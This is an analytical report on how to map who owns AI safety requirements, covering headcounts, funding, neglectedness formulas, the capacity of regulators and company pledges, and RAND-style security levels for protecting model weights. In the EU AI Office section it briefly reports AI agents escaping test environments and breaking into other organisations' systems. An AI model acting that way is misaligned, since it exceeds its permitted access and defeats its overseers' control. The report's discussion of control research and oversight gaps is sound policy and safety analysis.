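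The two counts are for different items on Sam Bowman's checklist, which are aligning broadly superhuman AI and making the roughly human-level systems that come before it trustworthy. If methods that work on today's models will fail on much stronger ones, 12 is the closer count for the first item. If those methods carry over, or if trustworthy early systems can do the remaining research, many of the 248 are contributing to both items. This is a disagreement about how AI works, which counting people won't settle.

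A tighter definition would still have prevented some argument. One participant asked whether the definition meant methods that work for AI of any capability, or methods good enough for the earliest superintelligent systems, which could then align their successors. Another objected to counting DeepMind's research on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, because debate doesn't scale indefinitely either. Several asked about missing groups, including MIRI. McAleese lists MIRI's technical work as closed in 2024, but MIRI still has what its employee Rob Bensinger called a "very small alignment research team".

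A map-maker can avoid most of this by publishing the total under each definition in use, with a list of the borderline groups. Anyone who disagrees can then reclassify a group and see how much the total changes.

### Following the money

Money is easier to add up than people, because funders publish many of their grants. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what each philanthropic funder gave to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The figures add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but both sums count some money twice because some funders give through others. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. The OpenAI Foundation made no such grants in 2025 but accounts for $250 million of the 2026 total.

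These totals are shakier than they look:

- Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks generally, which include pandemics as well as AI.
- Its $409 million combines a $324 million AI fund with an $85 million fund for catastrophic risks. A footnote to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* adds that the figure omits grants that Coefficient has not made public.
- The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list. The programme also covers biological defence, cyber defence and AI's effects on young people.
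- Forecasts can be far off. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main 2026 round to distribute $14–28 million and ended up recommending $63 million.

The bigger problem for a requirement map is that funders rarely break their spending down by requirement. Coefficient reports committing $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding combined. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) found that 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million of recommendations that year went to AI and 7% to biosecurity, but those shares don't show how the AI money was divided. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026), a set of machine-made fact checks, relays a finer breakdown of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants in 2024. Of the $28 million total, 68%, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. That figure is second-hand and two years old,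 but it fits McAleese's count, in which evaluations are one of the largest categories.

Most people who want a current breakdown will have to assign each grant to a requirement themselves. A single large grant can make an older count out of date. In September 2026, Coefficient disclosed that it was giving Redwood Research, which provided ten of the 11 FTEs in McAleese's control row, more than $70 million over two years. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year with computing and overheads (an illustrative figure), the grant could pay for about 70 people. Anyone who still cites the 11 FTEs as evidence that control is neglected is probably describing a gap that has started to close.

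None of this includes spending by governments or AI companies. Companies do much of the technical research, so a map based on philanthropy alone makes technical work look more neglected than it is.

### How neglected is advocacy?

In a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens tries to find neglected work directly. The executive summary covers 34 areas and 77 organisations, and puts funding for implementation at less than 10% of funding for research. Implementation here means getting governments and companies to adopt safety measures, through advocacy, communication and drafting laws.

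The 10% figure is rough. The report's summary, which Rethink Priorities wrote, attributes it to "quick estimates". In the body of the report, Dickens says he made no serious attempt to estimate how much work goes into research compared with policy and advocacy. His impression is that research receives much more, and he cites Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that governance researchers outnumber governance advocates three to one.

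McAleese's non-technical table gives a rough check on that ratio. It lists 79 FTEs under advocacy, 161 under research and 223 under "governance", which covers research institutes, company policy teams and regulators such as the European AI Office. Researchers therefore outnumber advocates by at least two to one, and by more if many governance staff are researchers. Green-Lowe's ratio is plausible, but it only compares people within governance, so it doesn't support the claim about all research funding.

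Dickens's choice of subject also limits what the report can show. Rethink Priorities commissioned a broad review of AI safety and governance to find neglected interventions. Dickens had three months, and narrowed it to advocacy about extinction risk and ways to make advanced AI go well for animals. He left out technical research because he thought it was much less neglected and because other people were better placed to find the gaps in it. He is open about these choices, and they were sensible given the time he had, but a funder can't use the report to judge whether advocacy is more neglected than, say, the security of model weights, which he didn't examine.

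His counts for individual tasks are more useful than the headline figure. He names seven organisations that talk to policymakers about extinction risk from AI, and warns that some have at most one full-time person doing it. He found three that draft legislation on that risk, one of them mostly defunct. He may have missed some because draft laws often stay private, but a person with experience of the work told him that few people do it and that more were needed. That conversation probably improved the count more than another week of reading websites would have. "Draft bills ready for legislators to sponsor" is narrow enough to go on a requirement map.

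### Asking experts instead

A headcount shows how crowded an area is, but a funder also needs to know what more money would achieve. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical safety and security research into 105 areas and asked specialists to rate them from 1 to 5 on two statements:

- Importance: solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
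- Tractability: another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

They multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. "Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns", roughly the study of which abilities will appear as models grow, scored highest, at 21.25. Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers came second with 20.22, and evaluations of deception, scheming and related abilities came third with 20.19. Six of the top ten areas were about improving evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

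The ranking is fragile because few people rated each area. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and the 53 who took part made 546 assessments, about five per area. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, the area would have scored 19.83 and dropped to third place. "Oversight and monitoring of LLM-agents", with nine raters and a score of 19.70, arguably has stronger support than the areas above it.

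The ratings are also probably biased, because the survey mainly invited people who had published in each area and encouraged them to rate only the areas they knew. People tend to think their own speciality matters, so it isn't very surprising that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues advise reading the results as directional.

The survey had no question about how many people work in each area. Crowding should still affect the tractability score, because the statement is about *additional* money. A high score for evaluations suggests that respondents still saw useful work to do there, even though it was already one of the larger categories.

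### What one more person is worth

Headcounts help to set priorities because extra effort usually has diminishing returns. A common simplification is that the value of work on a problem grows with the logarithm of the number of people:

*V* = *k* ln *N*

Here *N* is the number of people, and *k* reflects how important and tractable the problem is. The value of one more person is the slope of this curve, *k*/*N*. Each doubling of the workforce adds the same amount, so going from 10 to 20 people is worth as much as going from 100 to 200.

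Take evaluations with 100 people and control with 11, and suppose *k* is 1 for both:

| | Evaluations | AI control |
|---|---|---|
| People now | 100 | 11 |
| Value of one more person (*k*/*N*) | 0.010 | 0.091 |
| Value of ten more people | 0.095 | 0.65 |

One more person is worth about nine times as much in control. For ten more people, the ratio is about seven, because their arrival makes control noticeably more crowded. If Redwood's grant raises the number of people working on control to 80, the ratio for one more person falls from nine to 1.25.

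The rule also shows which counting errors matter. If McAleese has missed half the people in every category, the comparison doesn't change. But if he has missed twenty people in control and nobody in evaluations, the advantage falls from ninefold to about threefold. A map-maker short of time should therefore check the smallest numbers first.

*k* matters as much as *N*. If solving evaluations would reduce the risk ten times as much as solving control, one more person is worth slightly more in evaluations, even though more people already work on it. Dickens uses a version of the rule to argue for work on AI and animals. He supposes that an AI aligned with human wishes has a 20% chance of turning out badly for animals. The field gets much less than 20% as much money as AI safety (under 5% of AI safety resources, according to the summary), so money does more good there if cost-effectiveness varies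 inversely with the amount invested, which Dickens says is "maybe" the case. Dividing 20% by 5% suggests that it does about four times as much good. But this treats the 20% as the ratio of the two problems' *k*, which assumes that they are equally tractable and that a bad outcome for animals is as serious as the disaster AI safety tries to prevent.

The formula fails for a requirement that nobody is working on. At *N* = 0 the value of the first person is infinite, which would make every such requirement the best one to work on. A simple fix is to use *k* ln(1 + *N*/*m*), where *m* is roughly the number of people at which crowding starts to matter. The next person is then worth *k*/(*m* + *N*). With *m* = 10, the first person on a requirement is worth about twice as much as the twelfth person working on control, which is more believable.

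Some work needs a minimum scale before it achieves anything. If securing a hardware supply chain takes fifty engineers, the tenth contributes almost nothing unless forty more follow, and the fiftieth may be the most valuable. O'Brien and colleagues found eight areas that respondents rated as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. They include supply-chain security, access control, managing the keys that protect model weights, and computing that keeps data encrypted while in use. The others involve understanding models deeply, for instance by eliciting the knowledge a model contains. A funder who followed the 1/*N* rule and put $10 million into one of these areas could easily waste it. The funder would do better to find partners who can pay for the whole effort, or to spend the money on planning it.

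The rule also misleads when few people can do the work. Suppose a theoretical problem has four people on it because only ten in the world have the right mathematics. The formula implies that a fifth would be extremely valuable, but the other six may already have good jobs, and offering more money may just move one of them away from another safety problem. It is easier to find more people to draft AI legislation. Dickens points out that some lawyers specialise in writing bills and could turn a safety researcher's sketch into usable text without knowing anything about AI. Both requirements might have four people on the map, but a funder could double the number of drafters within months.

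## Checking whether a named owner can do the job

A requirement map that records only names can make a gap look filled. If the row for chip export controls reads "US Bureau of Industry and Security", it doesn't show whether the bureau has ten inspectors or a thousand. The same name can also appear on many rows. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the office's responsibilities at well over 100 when it had about 125 staff. A map could list the office as the owner of dozens of requirements, some of which might get only part of one person's time.

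It helps to record a requirement's nominal owner separately from that owner's real capacity. The nominal owner is the body that has been given the requirement or claims it. Its real capacity is what it has available to meet the requirement.

### A test in five parts

| Part | What to ask | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and skill | Are there enough people, and can they do this particular work? | Headcounts by unit, vacancies, job adverts, departures |
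| Money | Does the budget cover the task, and for how long? | Budgets, grants, lengths of contracts |
| Access | Can the owner see the models, chips or buildings concerned? | Statutes, access agreements, inspection records |
| Authority | Can it make others act when they would rather not? | Statutes, past fines, bans and orders |
| Commitment | Does it keep going when the task becomes costly or unpopular? | Missed deadlines, stalled cases, staff moved to other work, who can cancel the task |

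A named owner needs authority, skilled staff and money, and the weakest of these usually limits what it can do. An owner with five hundred good engineers still can't inspect a model it has no right to see. Some weaknesses are quicker to fix than others. A legislature can add money in one budget, but hiring specialists may take a year or two, and new authority usually needs a new law.

Commitment is the hardest part to judge in advance because it shows only when the task starts to harm the owner's other interests. The best evidence is what the owner did the last time that happened. If it hasn't happened yet, the next best evidence is who could cancel the task and how. For example, a chief executive can drop a company policy in an afternoon, but repealing a statute takes a legislative majority.

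A missed deadline is a reason to ask what happened, but the cause may not be a lack of capacity. The European Commission missed its deadline of 2 May 2025 for a code of practice for AI developers. This could suggest too few staff, but an official told Euronews (2025) that participants had asked for longer consultations.

### The Bureau of Industry and Security

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the controls meant to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. It has the authority to check buyers abroad, impose penalties, refer cases for prosecution, and put firms on the Entity List, which means exporters need a licence to supply them.

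The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) own enforcement figures look good. According to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*, penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS investigations led to 65 criminal convictions, and the bureau completed 1,840 checks on goods and buyers in 73 countries.

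These numbers cover everything BIS controls, though, not just AI chips. One case, against the chip-design software company Cadence, produced $95 million of the year's $108 million in civil penalties. Officers at US embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks, or roughly 1,600. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which relays reporting by The Atlantic, puts the number of BIS agents overseas at about a dozen. If the number was similar in 2025, each would have done around 135 checks, or one every two working days. The research group Epoch estimated that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*.

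BIS has fewer than 200 special agents in total and has asked Congress for 290 more, so by its own estimate it needs about two and a half times as many as it has. Former officials estimated that up to 50 skilled employees had left in 18 months, including experts on semiconductors and enforcement.

Commitment is the more serious problem. BIS added 142 entities to the Entity List in fiscal 2025, but after 9 October 2025 it added none until 23 November 2026, when it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. That was the first yearlong gap since 2008, and the favourable annual figures predate it.

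Four people familiar with BIS enforcement gave an explanation in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, saying that dozens of investigations involving Nvidia chips had nearly stopped because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputy obstructed them. A spokesman for Lutnick called any claim of interference "completely false". The sources are anonymous and some may have grievances, but the gap in the Entity List is on the public record, and it ended only after lawmakers pressured the department.

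BIS also lent agents to Lutnick's personal security detail, typically three or four at a time. Commerce said the arrangement was temporary and a response to threats against him. Three or four people are about 2% of the agents, so the loss to enforcement was probably small. It still suggests that enforcement is among the first work to lose staff when other needs arise. On 20 November, the department's inspector general opened an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips, which may answer some of the questions about whether BIS can do the job.

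The job is also growing. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that rent more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Somebody has to find out who is renting, which is harder than counting shipments.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, tests advanced AI models for the US government. In autumn 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

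CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026). That would pay for 20 researchers at $500,000 each, the illustrative cost used for Redwood's grant. The centre's leadership has also been unstable. Commerce hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in since.

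Even with more money and a permanent director, CAISI would still depend on developers' cooperation. Companies agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with it. If a company stopped sharing them, or ignored a bad result, CAISI could do little beyond telling the public, and it has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped.

CAISI is also moving closer to politics. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with Commerce. Some people think the move could bring the centre more attention and money, while critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that the industry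 dislikes. Both could happen, but neither would give CAISI a legal right to examine a model.

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has the legal powers that CAISI lacks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, with fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover, as Stan (2026) explained in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission, which the office is part of, can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market.

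Stan's 36 people work in the unit that evaluates models. The Commission's figure is slightly higher. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, says the AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Commission announced 38 more staff for the office as enforcement began (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 staff.

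Hiring is slow, perhaps because of the terms on offer. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites candidates for about 40 enforcement posts during 2027. The posts are open only to EU citizens, the first contract lasts one year, and the plan depends on a budget not yet agreed. Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in earlier adverts, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn over a million. The safety unit had no head for about 18 months, until the appointment reported in Bertuzzi's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025). The office closed applications for a lead scientific adviser in December 2024 but filled the post only around summer 2026, when its powers began. It can also call on 60 outside experts, whom the Commission appointed to a scientific panel in June, according to the European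 Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

The office has better access in law than in practice. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that in September the Commission was still building secure environments in which to test models itself. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, Virkkunen admitted that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* asks the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about themselves, such as test results and computing use.

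These incidents also exposed a gap in the AI Act, which generally exempts testing before a model's release. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Act would apply once a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. Companies may contest that reading in court, and even if it holds, the office can act only after a model escapes. So the office could carry out all its duties under the Act and still not meet the requirement that developers keep control of models they are testing. A map-maker should compare the owner's legal duties with the requirement before asking how well the owner performs them.

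Nobody knows yet how the office will behave under pressure. It made a reasonable start by sending its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its powers and putting further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November. A large fine on an American company would be a much harder test, because earlier EU fines have annoyed President Trump.

### Two company pledges

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, a well-known alignment researcher, led the team. It would have looked like one of the strongest entries on a list of names in the field.

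In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI said it dissolved the team to integrate the work more deeply into the rest of its research, which doesn't explain the missing compute.

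The pledge's wording also made it hard to check. "Over four years" could mean a fifth of the 2023 supply every year, or a total to be used up gradually, which might be only 5% a year. The pledge was also tied to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share of the company's compute would shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 supply would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. A checkable pledge would have given an amount for each quarter and named someone outside the company who could see the records.

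Anthropic's pledge failed in a different way. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped this as a general commitment in Version 3.0, in February 2026. It would still consider delaying, but only when it has a significant lead over its competitors.

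Anthropic mainly argued that a careful developer that stops alone may make the world less safe. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act and that some of the strongest safeguards would be very hard for one company to achieve alone.

The argument may well be right. If it is, the original pledge was never a dependable way to meet the requirement, because competitors were already an obvious possibility in 2023. A pledge to stop alone is weakest when rivals are close, which is also when the pressure to skip safeguards is greatest. Plans that rely on a pause must now depend on governments or on an agreement among developers.

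Anthropic at least made its change in a published document, so outsiders could correct their maps the same day. OpenAI's shortfall came out through resignations and leaks, ten months after the promise.

### Owners who work out of sight

The opposite mistake is to call a requirement unowned because the people working on it don't publish. Security teams, intelligence agencies and prosecutors have good reasons to keep quiet.

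The stalled chip investigations are an example. According to CBS News's sources, frustrated BIS investigators had begun passing cases to the FBI, so someone who looked only at BIS would have wrongly concluded that nobody was pursuing certain smuggling cases. One investigation that began at BIS concerned the server maker Super Micro. The Justice Department later charged the company's co-founder with smuggling $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, which he denies. CAISI's silence is similarly hard to interpret, because CAISI may be testing as many models as ever and telling only the White House.

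A few checks help:

- Ask the people at the receiving end. A developer knows whether a government has tested its model, and a chip exporter knows whether anyone has inspected its customers.
- Look for by-products that are hard to hide, such as job adverts, contracts, budget lines, court filings and audits.
- Ask a well-placed insider whether a new project would duplicate existing work. People who can't describe secret work can sometimes answer that.
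- Decide in advance what a real owner should have produced by now, and check whether it exists.

A search that finds no owner is weaker evidence when the work would be hard to detect. Suppose a map-maker starts by giving even odds that a hidden owner exists. If such an owner would leave a findable trace 70% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 23%. If the work is so secret that it would leave a trace only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%, and the row should probably read "unknown" and certainly not "filled".

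### Scoring the five owners

The scores below run from 0 (absent or far too little) to 2 (enough for the assigned task), with 1 for anything partial or untested. They are judgements, and the least certain is the 0 for commitment at BIS, which the inspector general's findings could justify raising. The Superalignment row describes the team as of spring 2024 and counts compute as money. Adding up the scores would be misleading, because Anthropic would get the highest total, eight out of ten, for a pledge it has withdrawn.

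| Owner | Assigned task | Capacity found | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Enforce chip export controls | Staff 1, money 1, access 1, authority 2, commitment 0 | Partial owner. More agents will help only if their superiors let them finish cases. |
| CAISI | Test advanced models for the US government | Staff 1, money 0, access 1, authority 0, commitment 0 | Nominal owner. It depends on developers to provide models and to act on the results. |
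| EU AI Office | Enforce the AI Act's rules for advanced models | Staff 1, money 1, access 1, authority 2, commitment 1 | Partial owner, and growing. Most testing before release lies outside its task. |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | Work out how to control superhuman AI | Staff 2, money 0, access 2, authority 0, commitment 0 | Nominal owner. It had the people but could not make the company hand over the compute. |
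| Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards fall short | Staff 2, money 2, access 2, authority 2, commitment 0 | No owner, except perhaps when Anthropic has a clear lead. |

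## Worked case: protecting AI developers from theft

In the late 2010s, people concerned with catastrophic risk noticed that few specialists were working to stop thieves from copying advanced AI systems. Since then, companies, researchers and funders have each taken on part of the job. Frontier developers can probably now keep out most criminals, but not a powerful state that makes stealing from them a priority.

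### From a failed job search to a career path

In February 2018 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, started looking for a full-time information security expert to help the organisations it funded. More than a year later it still hadn't found one. Two of its staff argued in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (Zabel and Muehlhauser, 2019) that more people who worry about global catastrophic risks (GCRs) should train for this work.

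They expected states and other skilled attackers to target the leading AI projects. A successful thief might be less careful than the original developer and deploy the technology first. Fear of theft could also do harm, because a developer with a lead will be less willing to spend time on safety checks if it worries that someone will steal the technology meanwhile. Biosecurity had a similar problem, because someone studying defences against a pathogen may write down weaknesses that would help a weapons programme.

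Security professionals told Zabel and Muehlhauser that the job market favored candidates. Good candidates could choose between jobs running large teams, with six- to seven-figure pay. Open Philanthropy was offering an unusual role with little prestige in the field, and it knew too little about security to judge the applicants well. It was also wary of letting a new hire learn where its grantees were vulnerable.

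A reader who had hired security consultants replied that hiring them had been no harder than hiring anyone else. Zabel and Muehlhauser explained that they wanted someone who could think through unfamiliar threats, possibly including targeted attacks by states. There were plenty of security professionals in 2019, but too few who could do this particular job and wanted to. A requirement map with a single row for "information security" would have missed this shortage, because the row would have looked well staffed.

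Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated demand at the time to be about 3 to 15 such people. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years, and plausible that it would exceed 75.

In May 2022, Ladish and Heim, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, argued that any safe path to advanced AI would take an extraordinary security effort. Jeffrey Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim on AI governance. They gave three reasons:

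- AI systems have a huge number of parts that an attacker could exploit. The paper on GPT-3, an early language model, had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some access to the models. The Linux kernel, one component among many, has over 20 million lines of code.
- Most attempts to secure anything so complex have failed, even when the stakes were as high as in the Manhattan Project.
- The attackers would probably include states, which are among the most capable hackers. AI has military uses and commercial value, and governments can read the same arguments about its importance as everybody else.

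Ladish and Heim thought that protecting an AI project from ordinary criminals was difficult but not extraordinarily so, yet companies were still failing at it. Teenagers were probably behind the 2020 takeover of prominent Twitter accounts, and there were early hints that teenagers had also carried out the 2022 hack of the chipmaker Nvidia.

A commenter who had worked at two large technology companies doubted that any company could keep out a state without another state's help, and noted that even American intelligence agencies have not stopped every mole. The commenter's ideal system would give no individual full control of any machine, and would require each change to be approved by more people than the expected number of spies on staff.

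In April 2023 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours added information security to its top recommendations. *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* reports that people at AI companies often said these roles were very important but hard to fill. Five years after Open Philanthropy began its search, employers were still short of candidates, but a large careers service was now directing people to these roles.

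### RAND's five security levels

By then there was wide agreement that security mattered, but no common way to say how much a developer had or needed. RAND published an interim report on the question in 2023 and the final version, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in May 2024. For the final report, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies.

RAND identified 38 attack vectors, or ways of gaining access to the weights, in nine categories. They range from out-of-date software and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them. Strong defenses in one category don't make up for weak defenses in another. For example, secure software won't stop an employee who has taken a bribe.

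RAND also defined five classes of attacker and estimated how feasible each attack vector was for each class. Eight vectors were probably feasible only for states, so a company that prepares for criminals may never have thought about them. Each of the five security levels is the protection needed against one class of attacker and includes everything required at the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Roughly what it demands |
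|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products, multi-factor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights stored only on servers, monitoring of every copy, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of defence |
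| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies, which can run more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption while the model runs, staff with experience against states, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which run only a handful | A network with no outside connection for weights not in production use, supervised access for everyone, highly trusted suppliers, eight layers |

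The limits on outgoing data work because the weights of a frontier model are large, often terabytes. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and a device physically prevents more than one megabyte a second from leaving the building. Copying them out would take at least 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would do little to stop theft and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

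The number of layers rises quickly because states may have methods that defenders don't know about. If, for illustration, an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer, and the layers fail independently, the chance of getting through all of them is 25% for two layers, about 6% for four and about 0.4% for eight. But if one administrator can switch off all eight, the attacker only has to recruit that person.

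The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on no more than a few dozen. The lower levels are therefore fairly dependable as a checklist, while SL4 and SL5 are closer to informed proposals.

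In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Who took the work on

Developers' own security teams do most of the daily work. Their position improved when developers began publishing frontier safety policies, which state what abilities in a model would trigger stricter safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, helped to invent these policies, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, says executives tend to see model development as essential to the company and security as nice to have. If a policy requires a certain level of security for a certain kind of model, weak security could delay the next product, so executives hire more security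 staff. Painter says he has seen this happen, though as METR's policy director he isn't a neutral witness. He also says RAND's report strongly influenced the levels of security in these policies.

However, some of the security conditions were weak. In 2025 RAND's Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 report, examined the policies of Google DeepMind and OpenAI in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo found that DeepMind planned only SL2, which isn't designed to stop criminal syndicates or insiders, for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. DeepMind has since published a new version of its policy. *AI companies aren't planning to secure* adds that DeepMind described its planned responses as recommendations and gave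 outsiders no way to hold it to them.

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, was the first group whose main job was to work out how a developer could reach SL5. In a talk that May, its co-leader Lisa Thiergart said it had about 40 people (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* later put the number at over 50, and by March 2026 the technical track alone had 100. Members include security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. Most presumably have other jobs, so the full-time equivalent is probably much smaller. The institute names six people on the core team.

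The Task Force doesn't expect developers to adopt SL5 immediately. It wants them to have the option by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. In March 2026 it published a first draft of a standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, a budget of up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. They start with the measures that take longest:

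- **Buildings.** Facilities need shielding against signals that leak from equipment, and entrances that let people through one at a time. Developers can't easily add these to a finished data centre.
- **Chips.** Today's commercial AI chips lack some of the necessary protections. New hardware features take years to develop, so developers have to approach chipmakers while the designs are still open.
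- **Staff.** The draft has five grades of vetting and monitoring, and anyone with unescorted access to the most sensitive areas needs the highest.

This is a good example of backchaining with dates. If a secure building takes three years to construct and a developer needs it in 2029, somebody has to start in 2026, even if work on the software can start later.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, are among the named contributors, so people who would have to implement the standard have helped to write it. Being listed doesn't mean that they endorse the whole document, and it doesn't commit their employers to anything. Thiergart and colleagues leave several large questions open, including whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centres against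 a state.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which the 2024 report had left out. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a thief who takes the latest methods could save years of work. These insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The 2026 report lists 44 attack vectors and defines another five levels. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means each person knows only part of the whole.

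*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), by another RAND team, presents a design for SL5 data centres and concludes that developers could build them now with proven technology. That is more optimistic than RAND's judgement two years earlier, but it applies only to running models that are already trained. The data centres would have fixed software, few connections and very limited physical access, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that is still training a model and changes its code every day would need a different design.

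### How secure developers are in late 2026

Most public ratings are outsiders' estimates. In May 2025, Thiergart thought most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few advanced ones might have begun on SL4, and some were much further behind. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* also put most of them between SL2 and SL3. In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3. Together, these estimates suggest slow progress, though the estimators may have relied on similar conversations.

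Anthropic says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated on 19 October 2026, that it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but can't promise a specific level of protection against future attackers. When it first adopted that goal, it excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, along with about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing. This level of protection is close to SL3, perhaps with some protection against less determined states. The company's February 2026 policy extended its security standard to insider threats. The policy also named SL4 in its recommendations for the industry, as the blogger Zvi noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic therefore recommends more security for the industry than it claims to have achieved itself.

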